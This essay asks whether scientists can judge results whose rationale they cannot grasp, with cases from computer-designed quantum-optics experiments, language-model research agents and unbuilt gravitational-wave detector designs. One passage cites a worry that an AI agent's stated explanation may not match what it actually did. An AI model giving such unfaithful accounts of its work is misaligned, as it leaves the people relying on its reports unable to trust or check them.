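# Whether humans can evaluate scientific results whose rationale they cannot readily grasp

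## What it means to judge a result without seeing why it holds

Scientists sometimes have to accept or reject a result before anyone can say why it holds. The result may be an experimental design, a measurement, an image, a formula or a theorem. Computers have made this common, first by running calculations too long for people to follow and later by searching for designs and proofs that nobody had proposed. Philosophers of science discuss the problem under headings such as epistemic opacity, trust in experts, and the difference between discovering a claim and justifying it.

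Rana Adhikari, a physicist at the California Institute of Technology, faced this problem while trying to improve LIGO, the American observatory that detects gravitational waves by comparing laser light from two four-kilometre arms. His team used a search program to assemble lasers, mirrors and other parts into new detector designs. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work*, Adhikari says he would have called one of the designs ridiculous if a student had brought it to him. The team took months to understand how it worked, but he estimates that it would have made LIGO 10 to 15% more sensitive from the start. The evidence came from a simulator, a program that uses accepted theory to compute how a proposed design would behave. *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (Krenn, Drori and Adhikari, 2023) reports 50 designs, found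 with a similar simulator, that outperformed a tuned version of LIGO's proposed successor.

The word "ridiculous" combines three judgements that can differ. The first is whether the result is correct, meaning that this arrangement of mirrors would be more sensitive. The second is why it holds, which here means what the extra three-kilometre ring of circulating light does. The third is whether the result is worth having. Extra sensitivity to colliding neutron stars matters to someone who wants to study neutron stars, but no simulation of mirrors can settle whether anyone should study them.

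In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, Heidari and Mohseni (2026) distinguish verified findings from understood ones. A verified finding is a claim whose correctness people have checked by methods their field accepts, such as replication or formal proof-checking. An understood finding is a verified one that members of the community can also explain, defend and contest. Doctors have long relied on findings that were only verified. They used general anaesthesia for more than a century without a complete account of its mechanism, and they still prescribe lithium that way. Whether a finding is worth having is a separate question. Heidari and Mohseni imagine an AI that predicts perfectly what people value, and they argue that it still could not set research priorities for them, just as a perfect election forecast could not replace the vote. Their argument concerns who has the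 authority to decide and leaves open how well people can judge the worth of something they do not understand, which probably varies from case to case. A patient can value a vaccine without understanding immunology, but a mathematician who values a theorem for the methods it opens up has to understand at least some of the proof.

### Opaque to whom, and when

The philosopher Paul Humphreys defined epistemic opacity in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009), and later writers have worked from his definition. A process is epistemically opaque to an agent X, such as a scientist, at time t if X does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". These are the elements that bear on whether the output deserves belief. They vary with the reader, since one mathematician needs to see a step that another finds too trivial to write down. Opacity can also change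 over time. The workings of the new detector were opaque to Adhikari's team in the first week and much less so some months later.

Humphreys also defined a stronger condition, essential opacity, in which an agent's nature makes it impossible for that agent to know all the relevant elements of a process. Most computer simulations are essentially opaque to humans because they run so many steps so quickly that no person or group could reproduce them in practice. People now have to evaluate methods that exceed their own abilities, a situation Humphreys called the "anthropocentric predicament." Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, finds this too pessimistic and treats human control over a method as a matter of degree. Scientists have more control the better they can establish that a tool meets the standards of their field, and the better at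 least one of them can trace how it reached its output.

Not all opacity comes from complexity. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, point out that a program may be a black box only to some users, for instance because a company keeps its workings secret.

By Humphreys's definition, most of science is opaque to most scientists. *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) uses the example of a particle-physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and five regional groups divided up the analysis. Hardwig wrote that many of the people named on such a paper will not know how a given number in it was reached. The experimenters could not have revised the theory that the measurement bore on, most theorists could not have run the experiment, and neither group could have built the equipment. Hardwig concluded that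 a person can have good reasons to believe a claim without having the evidence for it, if they have good reasons to think that someone else has that evidence.

Humphreys thought the parallel between relying on human specialists and relying on a machine was limited, because the opacity has a different source. When people divide up a job, each piece is still clear to the person who did it. Heidari and Mohseni use this fact to answer Hardwig's kind of argument, since a human expert's understanding exists somewhere in the community, where others can question it. Mo (2026), in *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, adds that a human who gives unreliable explanations loses credibility and can lose a career, while an AI agent risks neither. These differences are real, but they matter more for some of the three judgements than for others. Heidari and Mohseni allow that reliability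 may be enough for knowledge, but on their account a reliable machine does not supply understanding. The comparison with human specialists therefore does more to justify accepting a result as correct than to make up for a missing explanation.

### Finding a result and supporting it

People can arrive at a good idea by unreliable means. Mo recalls that the chemist August Kekulé claimed to have found the structure of benzene in a dream, and that penicillin was discovered by accident. The dream doesn't count against the structure, because chemists have other grounds for accepting it. In 1938 the philosopher Hans Reichenbach introduced the usual terms for this distinction. The context of discovery covers how someone arrived at a claim, and the context of justification covers the evidence and logic that support it.

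In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, Duede (2022) applies the distinction to deep neural networks, which learn from examples by adjusting huge numbers of internal weights. People generally cannot read off the rules these networks learn. Duede argues that scientists often do not have to justify what such networks produce, which philosophers had worried they could not do. If a network only points researchers towards a hypothesis, and they then support the hypothesis by separate means, the network's opacity does not weaken that support.

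One of Duede's cases comes from the mathematics of knots. Researchers suspected that a knot's geometric properties were connected to its algebraic ones, and they trained a network to predict an algebraic quantity, the signature, from a list of geometric measurements. The network was right about 78% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing, which strongly suggested that some relation existed. The researchers worked out which three measurements mattered most to the predictions, framed a conjecture, constructed counterexamples, and revised the conjecture into a theorem they could prove. The proof does not depend on the network.

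Duede's other case, on earthquakes, is less clear-cut. The best existing theory of where aftershocks strike scored 0.583 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, and a trained network scored 0.85. By comparing the network's forecasts with maps of known physical quantities, geophysicists identified three quantities, all related to stress in the rock, that they had not thought relevant. Duede holds that the revised theory stands on its own because it fits basic physics and predicts better than the old one, and this support is independent of the network. But part of the case for the three quantities was that they accounted for nearly all the variation in the network's forecasts, which is evidence about earthquakes only to the extent that the network was right about them. The real test here is the record of aftershocks, whereas the proof was enough for the knots.

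As Duede says, the argument does not apply when the network's output is itself the finding, such as a predicted protein structure. If nobody measures the protein, any support for the structure depends on the network. A good score on past examples helps, but it can mislead. Ratti describes how a network may classify medical images as cancer or non-cancer with high accuracy by picking up non-medical information accidentally left in them. Fresh test images from the same source would carry the same information, so the score would stay high.

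In 1977 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map, using a computer to check 1,834 basic cases one at a time, by the same steps a person would have taken. In *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, Duede and Davey (2024) imagine a mathematician who instead trains a network to recognise which cases four colours can handle. The network has made no mistakes in testing and classifies all 1,834 cases as colourable. Duede and Davey deny that this gives the mathematician purely rational grounds for the theorem, since nobody knows what procedure the network followed. They apply the same rule to an example from the philosopher Tyler Burge, a mathematical genius whose explanations no one can follow. They argue that a long record of success would justify some confidence in the genius's claims but would not provide mathematical knowledge.

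Their remedy is to have the network write a structured proof and have a second program, whose workings people understand, check every step. The network remains opaque, and the proof may be too long for anyone to read, but people can now base their belief in the result on the checker.

*The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026) argues that critics ask too much of the reasons a machine gives for its output, since scientists cannot reliably introspect on their own reasoning either. The reasons scientists publish are a case for the claim, which others can weigh, rather than a report of how they came to the idea. Mo is more worried that an AI agent's explanation may not match what it did. Both seem right, but about different kinds of statement. A reader can check a derivation without knowing how it was produced, but needs a statement such as "the control experiment came out negative" to be a true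 report of what happened.

### How much a check is worth

Support comes in amounts, and a formula from probability theory keeps track of them:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The odds on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is the probability of seeing that evidence if the claim is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Evidence with a ratio of 1 does not change the odds.

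In an invented example, a search program has produced 1,000 designs, and experience suggests that 10% of them work. A check passes 95% of working designs and 5% of faulty ones, so 95 of the 100 working designs pass, along with 45 of the 900 faulty ones. Someone who doesn't understand a design can therefore still conclude, once it passes, that it has 95 chances in 140 of working, or about 68%. Put in terms of odds, passing the check multiplies the odds that a design works by 19 (95% divided by 5%), from 1 to 9 to 19 to 9.

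If a second check has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent of the first one's, a pass multiplies the odds by 19 again and raises belief to about 98%. Now suppose the second check is another simulator built on the same wrong assumption as the first. It still passes 95% of working designs, but it also passes 90% of the faulty designs that passed the first check. A pass then multiplies the odds by only 95/90, or about 1.06, and raises belief from 68% to 69%.

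Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, used this arithmetic to ask when a layperson should be moved by a second expert who agrees with the first. A guru's devoted followers add no evidence, however many there are, because they would agree with the guru whether or not the guru was right. A second expert who agrees with the first only 40% of the time also adds none if that rate is the same whether the claim is true or false. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". Coady, in *When experts disagree*, objects that the principle Goldman draws from this does not hold in general and that the formal argument for it rests on an illegitimate assumption. The calculation is safe for checks with known error rates, where the value of a second check depends on how many of the errors missed by the first it can catch.

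The same calculation can estimate how much the recoil that Adhikari imagined should lower confidence in a design. Suppose, again for illustration, that experts find half of all working designs beautiful and 40% of faulty ones. Beauty then has a likelihood ratio of 1.25, which raises the probability that a design works from 10% to about 12%. Ugliness lowers it to between 8 and 9%. If a design has already passed the check and has a 68% probability of working, finding it ugly should lower that only to about 64%, provided that looks and test results are independent. It would take about thirteen independent signs as strong as beauty to equal one pass. Real ratios might be higher or lower, and may differ between detectors and theories.

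The obvious source for an opaque process's error rate is its record. Goldman notes that someone who knows no astronomy cannot judge a forecast of a solar eclipse in Santa Fe in April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it was right. Enough correct forecasts can show people that a forecaster is reliable, even if they have no idea how the forecasts work. According to reliabilism, whether a belief is justified depends entirely on whether the process that produced it usually yields true beliefs.

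A check's record can make it look more reliable than it is, though. The 5% in the example applies to designs that nobody selected for their scores. If a search program instead picks the designs that score highest in a simulator, and the simulator contains a mistake, faulty designs that score well because of the mistake will collect at the top of the list. If half of the faulty designs passed instead of 5%, a pass would raise belief from 10% to only about 17%. When nobody can yet explain a result, knowing that it passed is therefore not much use without also knowing what people checked and what the check depended on.

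## Quantum-optics experiments designed by search software

The search software that Adhikari's team used on LIGO was first used to design tabletop experiments. Mario Krenn, a physicist then working with Anton Zeilinger at the University of Vienna, wanted to make a state of light that nobody had yet produced. The state required several entangled photons, which share one quantum state, so that measuring one determines what the others will show.

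In 1989 Daniel Greenberger, Michael Horne and Zeilinger described an entangled state of four photons, now called a GHZ state after their initials. Physicists write it as |0000⟩ + |1111⟩, where 0 and 1 are the two levels each photon can have. Measuring one photon may give either level, but the other three will then match it. Krenn's group wanted a version with three photons and three levels, |000⟩ + |111⟩ + |222⟩, which could be useful in secure communication and quantum computing. They used different values of a photon's orbital angular momentum as the levels. Orbital angular momentum is roughly how tightly the light wave twists around its direction of travel.

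Scientific American's *AI Designs Quantum Physics Experiments beyond What Any Human Has Conceived* describes how, in late 2013, the group spent weeks drawing setups on blackboards and calculating what each would produce, but none of them worked.

Intuition is of little help in this kind of problem. The state is a sum of terms, and each optical part acts on all of them at once, so a part that fixes one term can spoil another. There are also far too many arrangements to try by hand. Krenn, Malik and colleagues (2015), in *Automated Search for new Quantum Experiments*, estimate roughly 10¹⁵ for a modest list of parts.

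### MELVIN's random search

Krenn first wrote a program that calculated the output of a given setup, then extended it to assemble setups as well. He called it MELVIN.

MELVIN starts with a toolbox of optics laboratory parts, such as beam splitters, mirrors, prisms, and holograms that change a photon's twist. Two crystals can each convert laser light into an entangled pair of photons, so four photons leave along four paths. MELVIN places parts at random in those paths and in two empty ones beside them.

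Next it calculates the resulting state, treating every part as a rule for rewriting an algebraic expression. If a[ℓ] stands for a photon in path a with twist ℓ, a beam splitter joining paths a and b makes these replacements:

a[ℓ] → (b[ℓ] + i·a[−ℓ]) / √2

b[ℓ] → (a[ℓ] + i·b[−ℓ]) / √2

In words, the photon either crosses to the other path or stays in its own with its twist reversed, and the state includes both possibilities. Suppose one photon arrives in each path, a[3] and b[−3]. Multiplying out the replacements gives four terms. The two in which the photons leave by different paths have opposite signs and cancel. The other two add up to a state proportional to a[−3]² + b[3]², so the photons always leave by the same path. Physicists have known this effect since 1987. A reader can redo the algebra on paper, and a full design needs only more of the same algebra.

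MELVIN then compares the state with the user's criteria. It runs quick checks first and drops a setup if, for example, light from the two crystals never mixes. Krenn, Erhard and Zeilinger (2020) explain in *Computer-inspired Quantum Experiments* that loosening the target also helped. They gave the program more than two million times as many ways to succeed by accepting any state that differed from the GHZ state only in the labels of its levels and the relative phases of its terms. In a search for a type of logic gate, they deliberately kept the criteria loose because a person could often repair a near miss, so passing meant only that a design deserved a look.

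When a setup passes, the program strips out redundant parts and reports what is left. It can also store the setup as a new tool. One task was to find setups that move a photon through a fixed cycle of states. Without storage, 250 hours of searching produced no cycles of three or eight states. With storage, the program took an average of about 90 minutes to find a three-state cycle and three and a half hours to find an eight-state cycle.

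Krenn started MELVIN one evening, and by the next morning it had tried a few hundred thousand setups and found one that worked, according to Scientific American's *Physicists Unleash AI to Devise Unthinkable Experiments*. In about 150 hours on a notebook computer, MELVIN found 51 setups for states with different kinds of entanglement, including the three-level GHZ state.

The MELVIN paper explains the GHZ design in stages. Each crystal's pair can have one of three twist values, which makes nine combinations. A sorter keeps only the combinations in which both values are even or both are odd. Since 0 is even and +1 and −1 are odd, 1 + 4 = 5 combinations remain. Detecting one of the four photons in a chosen mixture of levels leaves the other three entangled, but one of those has only two levels. To give it a third, the design shifts the twist of the detected photon and combines that photon with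 another at a beam splitter, which erases the information about which crystal the photons came from.

Even after this explanation was published, Krenn told Scientific American that he still found the design "very difficult to intuitively understand", although he could calculate it perfectly. He lacked some understanding of the design, but it was not opaque in Humphreys's sense, because he could follow every step from the crystals to the detectors and had everything he needed to judge whether it was correct. More than three years after the search, experimenters built the setup and produced the state.

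Some of the odd features in MELVIN's designs had a physical reason and others came from the limited set of parts it could use, but nobody could have told the two kinds apart by how strange they looked. In 50 of the 51 setups, one path ran from its crystal to a detector without meeting any of the others, which seems to waste a photon. Leaving that path alone excludes events that would spoil the state. Sometimes one crystal emits both pairs and the other emits nothing, and with one path isolated, those events can never set off all four detectors, so the experimenters never count them. Some designs also had beam splitters where a physicist would have put a grey filter, because MELVIN's toolbox contained no filters.

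The designs were correct, but they did not impress everyone. Nicolas Gisin, a physicist at the University of Geneva, said he was "not impressed". Seth Lloyd of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology thought the method could help to produce useful states, but he compared it with the simulations that chemists had long run on new drugs. Both were judging the value of the work, which did not require them to doubt the calculations.

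### A result that looked like a bug

In early 2016 Krenn sat in a Vienna café with printouts of a solution that made no sense to him. He had given MELVIN two crystals, each producing photon pairs entangled across three levels, and expected it to reach at most 3 × 3 = 9 levels, but this solution had ten. He told Scientific American that his first thought was "My program has a bug because the solution cannot exist".

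The solution relied on a technique from the early 1990s. Xin Yu Zou, Li Jun Wang and Leonard Mandel had published one version in 1991, and Zeilinger himself had published another in 1994. In Zeilinger's version, both photons from one crystal travel through a second crystal that can also emit a pair, and the paths overlap exactly. Nothing about a detected pair then reveals which crystal it came from. In quantum theory the amplitudes for the two possibilities add before anyone squares them to get a probability. If each crystal alone would emit 1,000 pairs a second, and φ is the phase difference between the two, the combined rate is

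1,000 × |1 + e^(iφ)|² pairs a second,

which ranges from 4,000 down to zero. At zero, two working crystals together produce no light.

The toolbox did not contain this technique. MELVIN had placed its two crystals inside an interferometer, a device that splits a path and rejoins it, and Krenn eventually realised that this was equivalent to having more than two crystals with overlapping paths. The group could then generalise immediately. With four crystals and four detectors, for instance, interference should make either all four detectors click or none. A team led by Lan-Tian Feng at the University of Science and Technology of China, working with Krenn, later built this experiment on a chip and collected data for more than 16 hours.

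Aephraim Steinberg, a physicist at the University of Toronto, called the result gorgeous and said that, as far as he knew, nobody had thought of this generalisation in the intervening decades. But Eric Cavalcanti of Griffith University said such algorithms were still far from having new ideas. They can both be right, because MELVIN's output was a list of parts and positions, and it became a general method only when Krenn recognised what the arrangement was equivalent to. His group named the method entanglement by path identity.

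### Experiments as graphs

While simplifying MELVIN's solutions, the group noticed that the solutions resembled mathematical graphs, which are points joined by lines. They built their next program, THESEUS, around this resemblance. In *Conceptual understanding through efficient inverse-design of quantum optical experiments* (Krenn, Kottmann and colleagues, 2020), each point stands for a photon's path to a detector, and each line stands for a source that can emit a pair of photons into the two paths it joins. The line's colour gives the photons' level, and its weight gives the amplitude for emitting the pair.

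Take four paths, a, b, c and d, and four sources. Two of them, a–b and c–d, emit photons at level 0. The other two, a–c and b–d, emit photons at level 1. Sources of this kind fire rarely and at random, and the experimenters keep only the events in which each detector receives one photon. If two different sources fire, there are six possibilities:

| Sources that fire | Photons in a, b, c, d | What the experimenters do |
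|---|---|---|
| a–b and c–d | 1, 1, 1, 1 | keep it as 0000 |
| a–c and b–d | 1, 1, 1, 1 | keep it as 1111 |
| a–b and a–c | 2, 1, 1, 0 | discard it |
| a–b and b–d | 1, 2, 0, 1 | discard it |
| a–c and c–d | 1, 0, 2, 1 | discard it |
| b–d and c–d | 0, 1, 1, 2 | discard it |

Only two combinations cover every path exactly once. Mathematicians call such a combination a perfect matching. The amplitude of each is the product of its two weights, so the state is

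w(ab)·w(cd) |0000⟩ + w(ac)·w(bd) |1111⟩.

With equal weights this is the four-photon GHZ state.

Unequal weights can lower the fidelity, which measures how close a state is to the target, with 1 for a perfect match. If the two terms have positive amplitudes A and B, the fidelity is (A + B)² / 2(A² + B²). Suppose three weights are 0.1 and the fourth, w(ab), is 0.2. Then A is 0.02, B is 0.01 and the fidelity is 0.9. Lowering w(ab) to 0.1 raises it to 1. THESEUS finds such corrections by repeatedly calculating how a small change in each weight would affect the fidelity, then adjusting all the weights slightly to raise it. MELVIN could not do this, because a mirror is either in the setup or not.

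THESEUS begins with every possible line, which for four paths and two levels means 24. Its objective function, the number it tries to make small, is

(1 − fidelity) + α × (sum of the sizes of all weights),

where α is a small positive number, so the program also favours small weights. Once the fidelity exceeds a threshold such as 0.95, it deletes a line, adjusts the remaining weights and tries again. It stops when it cannot lose another line without failing the target. The example above needs only four of the original 24.

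The new program, THESEUS, took under 15 minutes to find as many states as MELVIN had found in 150 hours on the same benchmark, which was 51. It also took one second to find a design for a kind of logic gate that was simpler than the result of an earlier search, which had used 150,000 processor-hours.

People also understood THESEUS's output sooner. Krenn and colleagues recall needing weeks or even months to work out the principles behind some of the older solutions, but almost no time for those from THESEUS. Scientific American reports that understanding took days or weeks with MELVIN and came "almost immediately" with its successor. Nobody ran a controlled comparison, and by 2020 the group had years of practice, so practice may explain part of the difference. Still, a graph with very few lines leaves less to interpret. Renato Renner, a physicist at ETH Zurich who reviewed the paper, credited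 that feature with making the solutions easier to understand.

The group had designed the search to produce simple graphs, meaning graphs with few lines. Simplicity makes a design easier to read and perhaps easier to build, but it is not evidence that the design works. A graph with twice as many lines and the same fidelity would produce the target just as well.

To show that they had understood the solutions, Krenn and colleagues used a criterion from the philosopher Henk de Regt. On his account, scientists understand a phenomenon if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without doing the exact calculation. One of their examples is a GHZ state with six photons and three levels. Graph theory had seemed to rule it out, because any suitable graph contains an extra perfect matching that adds an unwanted fourth term. THESEUS returned a graph with this state:

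ω|000000⟩ + ω|111111⟩ + ω|222222⟩ + ω³|110220⟩

The unwanted term is still there, but its amplitude shrinks much faster than those of the other terms as ω gets smaller. At ω = 0.1 it is 10,000 times less likely than any of the wanted terms. The drawback is that the rate of usable events falls with ω². Once the group had seen the trick, they could apply it to more photons and more levels without running the program again, and they knew how much it would reduce the event rate.

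### Entangling photons from separate sources

In 2021 Krenn's group began work on a third program, PyTheus, which extended the graph method to measurements, communication and logic gates. In *Digital Discovery of 100 diverse Quantum Experiments with PyTheus* (2022), Ruiz-Gonzalez, Arlt and colleagues write that in several cases they could not help understanding why a solution worked. One of the hundred designs, however, was much harder to accept.

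It concerned entanglement swapping, which Zeilinger and others had proposed in 1993. Their scheme starts with two entangled pairs of photons, A with B and C with D. A device in the middle performs a Bell-state measurement on B and C, which finds them in one of four standard entangled states. *A Multiparticle Generalization of Entanglement Swapping* explains that, whichever state this is, A and D also end up in one of the four, although they have never interacted. Experimenters first observed this in 1998, and it is now a building block of quantum networks.

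Sören Arlt, a student of Krenn's, used PyTheus to look for the best way to entangle two photons that have no common source. The target was an entangled pair in paths a and d, and the graph could have no line between a and d because that line would represent a common source. PyTheus returned a design that started without entangled pairs and used no Bell-state measurement, though physicists had thought both were necessary. "I was convinced that it must be wrong," Krenn told Quanta Magazine.

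The design is almost the same as the four-path example above, which also has no line between a and d. The one change is that the photons in b and c now always have the same level, say 1, whichever sources fire. The two perfect matchings then give

|0⟩ₐ|0⟩_d + |1⟩ₐ|1⟩_d, with b and c both at level 1.

When the detectors on b and c each register a photon and a and d each contain one, the photons in a and d are entangled, although none of the four sources emits an entangled pair. The entanglement arises because the four photons could have come from either of two pairs of sources, and nothing in b or c reveals which pair it was.

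Krenn's team confirmed the design with a separate mathematical analysis. This was a good check against a bug in PyTheus but a weaker check on the physics, because the analysis and the program relied on the same theory. Both assumed, for example, that photons from different sources can be made so similar that it is impossible to tell which source each came from.

Wang, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Entangling independent particles by path identity*, tested the design in Xiao-Song Ma's laboratory at Nanjing University. They sent laser pulses through a crystal and reflected the light back through it, so that one crystal served as all four sources. They moved mirrors so that photons on the same path arrived at the same time, whichever source they came from. They then ran a Bell test, which combines correlations measured at several detector settings into one number, S. If each photon carried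 predetermined results for every possible measurement, S could not exceed 2. The team measured 2.27 ± 0.08. The fidelity with the intended state was 0.868 ± 0.007, and any value above 0.5 indicates entanglement.

They also tried a version that the 1993 scheme does not allow, in which they detected b but not c. This version can go wrong in the case shown in the fourth row of the table, where two photons arrive in b and none in c. They dimmed the two sources that feed b to make this case rare. The fidelity fell to 0.614 ± 0.011, which is still above 0.5.

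Krenn co-wrote the paper, so the designers were involved in the test. But the results were photon counts, which would have shown no entanglement if the theory had been wrong.

Quanta Magazine describes the machine's configuration as simpler than Zeilinger's. It needs neither entangled sources nor the Bell-state measurement, and it can work with one fewer detected photon, though it uses four photon-pair sources instead of two. Its simplicity did not persuade Krenn, who thought the design looked wrong because it was unfamiliar.

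Other physicists were approaching the same possibility through theory. *Colloquium* (2026), a review of quantum information with identical particles, describes 2022 work in which Castellini and others showed that independently prepared identical particles can produce entanglement swapping without a Bell-state measurement. Wang and colleagues also cite a related 2022 experiment that used a network of beam splitters. People could therefore find the idea themselves, although it was new to those who had asked for it.

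The approach also extends to larger cases. The standard method needs six extra photons to entangle three pairs at once. Ruiz-Gonzalez and colleagues used PyTheus to find a design that needs four.

### Language models that use the design software

A person still had to give PyTheus its target. Since 2024, researchers have used language models to take over some of the work around such programs. The simplest systems turn a request in plain English into an experimental setup. *Anubuddhi* (2025) reports a system that designed and simulated 13 standard experiments from one-line prompts. These experiments are already in textbooks, so a physicist can judge the output against a known answer.

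*Meta-Designing Quantum Experiments with Language Models* (2024) addresses generalising, the step that had taken Krenn's group the most thought. The language model writes a computer program that generates a design for every size of a given family of states. The paper lists families at four, six and eight particles, including several whose general solution was previously unknown. A program that gives correct designs for sizes not among its examples has captured a pattern, and people can test this without understanding the pattern. They can also read the code, which may be the quickest way to learn the pattern.

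Arlt, Gu and Krenn (2025), in *Towards autonomous quantum physics research using LLM agents*, went further and had language models choose the targets. Their system, AI-Mandel, consists of several copies of OpenAI's o4-mini with different instructions. One reads abstracts of physics papers and proposes an idea. A second judges whether the idea is new and a third judges whether it is feasible, and each can accept it or send it back. Another translates accepted ideas into instructions for PyTheus and corrects those instructions if the program returns an error.

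The system accepted 187 ideas, and PyTheus found a design for 184 of them. The three physicists went through all 184, picked the seven they considered most interesting, and developed two into papers. They think many of the others could also become papers or student projects. Getting a design had become nearly automatic, but experts still had to read the designs to decide which deserved attention.

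A successful run of PyTheus means only that the program found a setup for the target in the instruction file, and that target may not cover everything the idea was meant to achieve. One of the seven ideas was to teleport a quantum state around a closed loop of stations so that it returns with a measurable phase shift. Arlt and colleagues write that the exact design needed to guarantee such a shift is still an open question.

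Another of the seven was a way to exchange the states of two distant photons without first sharing entanglement between them. While analysing the design, the physicists saw that it could be generalised and noticed by accident that one of its core components was a new form of quantum teleportation. AI-Mandel, which ran on a model that newer ones have since surpassed, had produced the component without identifying it as teleportation.

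## Gravitational-wave detector designs that have not been built

A gravitational wave stretches space in one direction and squeezes it at right angles to that. LIGO splits a laser beam between its two arms and lets the returning beams interfere, so the light at the detector depends on the difference between the arms' lengths. A passing wave changes that difference by less than the width of a proton. Mirrors in each arm send the light back and forth about 300 times to enlarge the effect, but noise can still hide it. Photons reach the detector at random, which matters most at high frequencies, and they push the mirrors at random, which matters most at low frequencies. Physicists call these two effects quantum noise, and more laser power reduces the first but increases the second. Heat jitter in the mirror coatings and shaking of the ground add more noise.

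### A grid that can become many detectors

In their detector paper, Krenn and colleagues estimate that ten optical parts can be arranged in more than 100 million layouts, too many to try one by one. They started from a single oversized layout, which they call a quasi-universal interferometer. It is a square grid of cells, each with four mirrors around either a beam splitter or a Faraday isolator, a device that routes light differently depending on its direction. Lasers or sources of squeezed light feed three sides of the grid, and the detector sits on the fourth. Squeezed light has less quantum noise in one property and more in another.

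Making a mirror fully transparent has nearly the same effect as removing it. A program can therefore change the layout by gradually adjusting numbers, much as THESEUS did with the weights of its lines. With the right settings, the grid becomes Voyager, LIGO's proposed successor. The free parameters include the reflectivity, position and mass of the mirrors, the power of the lasers, and the distances between parts. A grid of 3×3 cells has up to 187 free parameters, and a grid of 5×5 cells has 463.

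In simplified form, the program tries to minimise this objective function:

(sum over 100 frequencies of log(noise / response to a wave)) + (penalties for too much light in any part or at the detector)

Because of the logarithm, halving the noise counts equally at every frequency. The limits came from the plans for Voyager. No light path could exceed 4 kilometres, suspended masses had to be between 10 grams and 200 kilograms, and every part lost at least five millionths of the light that reached it.

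The search program, Urania, began with thousands of grids, many of them random. It adjusted 1,000 in parallel, returned most often to the best ones, and tried deleting parts as it went. The whole search took about 1.5 million processor-hours. Progress came in jumps when a run found a new strategy, with long flat stretches in between.

For a fair comparison, the team also tuned more than 50 of Voyager's parameters separately for each frequency band. They reasoned that any design that still outperformed Voyager must have a better layout. This assumes that the tuning came close to the best possible Voyager. Methods of this kind usually achieve this but cannot guarantee it.

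| Target | Frequencies (Hz) | Designs found | Largest gain over tuned Voyager | Largest gain over original Voyager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-purpose | 20–5,000 | 7 | 4.2 times | 6.8 times |
| Black holes from the earliest stars | 10–30 | 10 | 2.2 times | 9.5 times |
| Supernovae | 200–1,000 | 3 | 4.0 times | 5.0 times |
| Aftermath of neutron-star mergers | 800–3,000 | 39 | 5.3 times | 9.0 times |

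The paper gives the total as 50, but the four counts add up to 59, which is also the number plotted in its chart of the public catalogue. The gains are maximum values. On average, the best supernova design improves on tuned Voyager by a factor of 1.6, and the best neutron-star design by 4.1. A detector twice as sensitive can detect the same event twice as far away, so it surveys eight times the volume. By this rule, the neutron-star design would record about 69 times as many events as tuned Voyager.

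### Making sense of the designs

Adhikari told Quanta Magazine that the program's first outputs were "just a mess", with no symmetry or beauty. The team did most of the clean-up with a program that made each mirror fully transparent or fully reflective and kept the change if it barely affected the sensitivity. This removed most of the lasers and squeezed-light sources. The physicists then simplified the designs further, for example by replacing short pairs of mirrors that only shifted the light's phase with single mirrors that produced the same shift.

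For the neutron-star design, the team gave up half the sensitivity for a layout with fewer parts that they could explain. If the loss is even across the band, the gain in events falls from 69-fold for the more complex design to about ninefold for the simpler one.

The paper explains three designs in detail. The all-purpose one contains the extra three-kilometre ring that Adhikari's team took months to understand. The paper calls it a filter cavity and compares its role to a scheme called variational readout, which can be written in two lines. Let a be the random fluctuation in the light's amplitude and p the fluctuation in its phase. Fluctuations in amplitude push the mirrors, and the moving mirrors shift the phase. Leaving out scale factors, the light that comes back carries

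amplitude: a

phase: p − K·a + signal

where K is the strength of the push, which is greater at low frequencies. Anyone who measures the phase alone also picks up K·a. Adding K times the amplitude to the phase gives p + signal, and the noise from the push has gone. Since K changes with frequency, the mixture has to change too, and light gets the right mixture at each frequency by passing through a suitable filter cavity.

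Adhikari's team traced the principle to work done decades earlier by Russian physicists, which nobody had pursued experimentally. The paper cites a 2001 article by Jeff Kimble, Kip Thorne and three others. Urania's design differs from the published scheme in that a little light leaks from the filter cavity back into the interferometer, where its pressure acts on the mirrors like a weak spring. In the simulation, this improves sensitivity at 30 hertz by a factor of 1.4.

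Caltech Experimental Gravity's *Generative Optical Design*, a web page by Adhikari's research group, explains the all-purpose design differently. It attributes the gain to a way of recycling the signal that offsets an unwanted effect of the arm cavities and so widens the range of frequencies. The paper's explanation, variational readout, is better supported because the team calculated how amplitude fluctuations reach the detector and found them strongly suppressed at all frequencies, as variational readout requires. Most designs in the catalogue have no such explanation. Hanks reports in The Debrief that many of the tricks remain baffling, and Klimesch and Krenn argue in *Computational Discovery of Interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* that physicists will need new analysis tools to understand such designs.

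Adhikari's estimate that LIGO could have been 10 to 15% more sensitive isn't directly comparable to the gains in the table. He gave it in an interview, and Quanta reports no calculation behind it. The gains in the table come from simulations, compare the designs with a detector that doesn't exist yet, and count only quantum noise and laser noise. An expert's guess that allows for the other problems of a real observatory could reasonably be much lower. The improvement Adhikari describes would still be valuable, since a detector that is 10% more sensitive covers about 33% more volume of space, and one that is 15% more sensitive covers about 52% more.

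### What the simulations leave out

According to Caltech Experimental Gravity, nobody has built any of the layouts. The case for them depends on Finesse, a simulator the LIGO community developed and uses as its standard tool, and on what the team used it to calculate.

The main search left out thermal noise. The physicists calculated it afterwards for their simplified designs and found it "unacceptably high" in those with very short cavities. The narrow beam in a short cavity covers only a small patch of each mirror, so the coating's jitter averages out less. They raised the minimum cavity length from 10 centimetres to 5 metres and tuned the designs again. Even so, the all-purpose design needs better mirror coatings to deliver its full gain at low frequencies.

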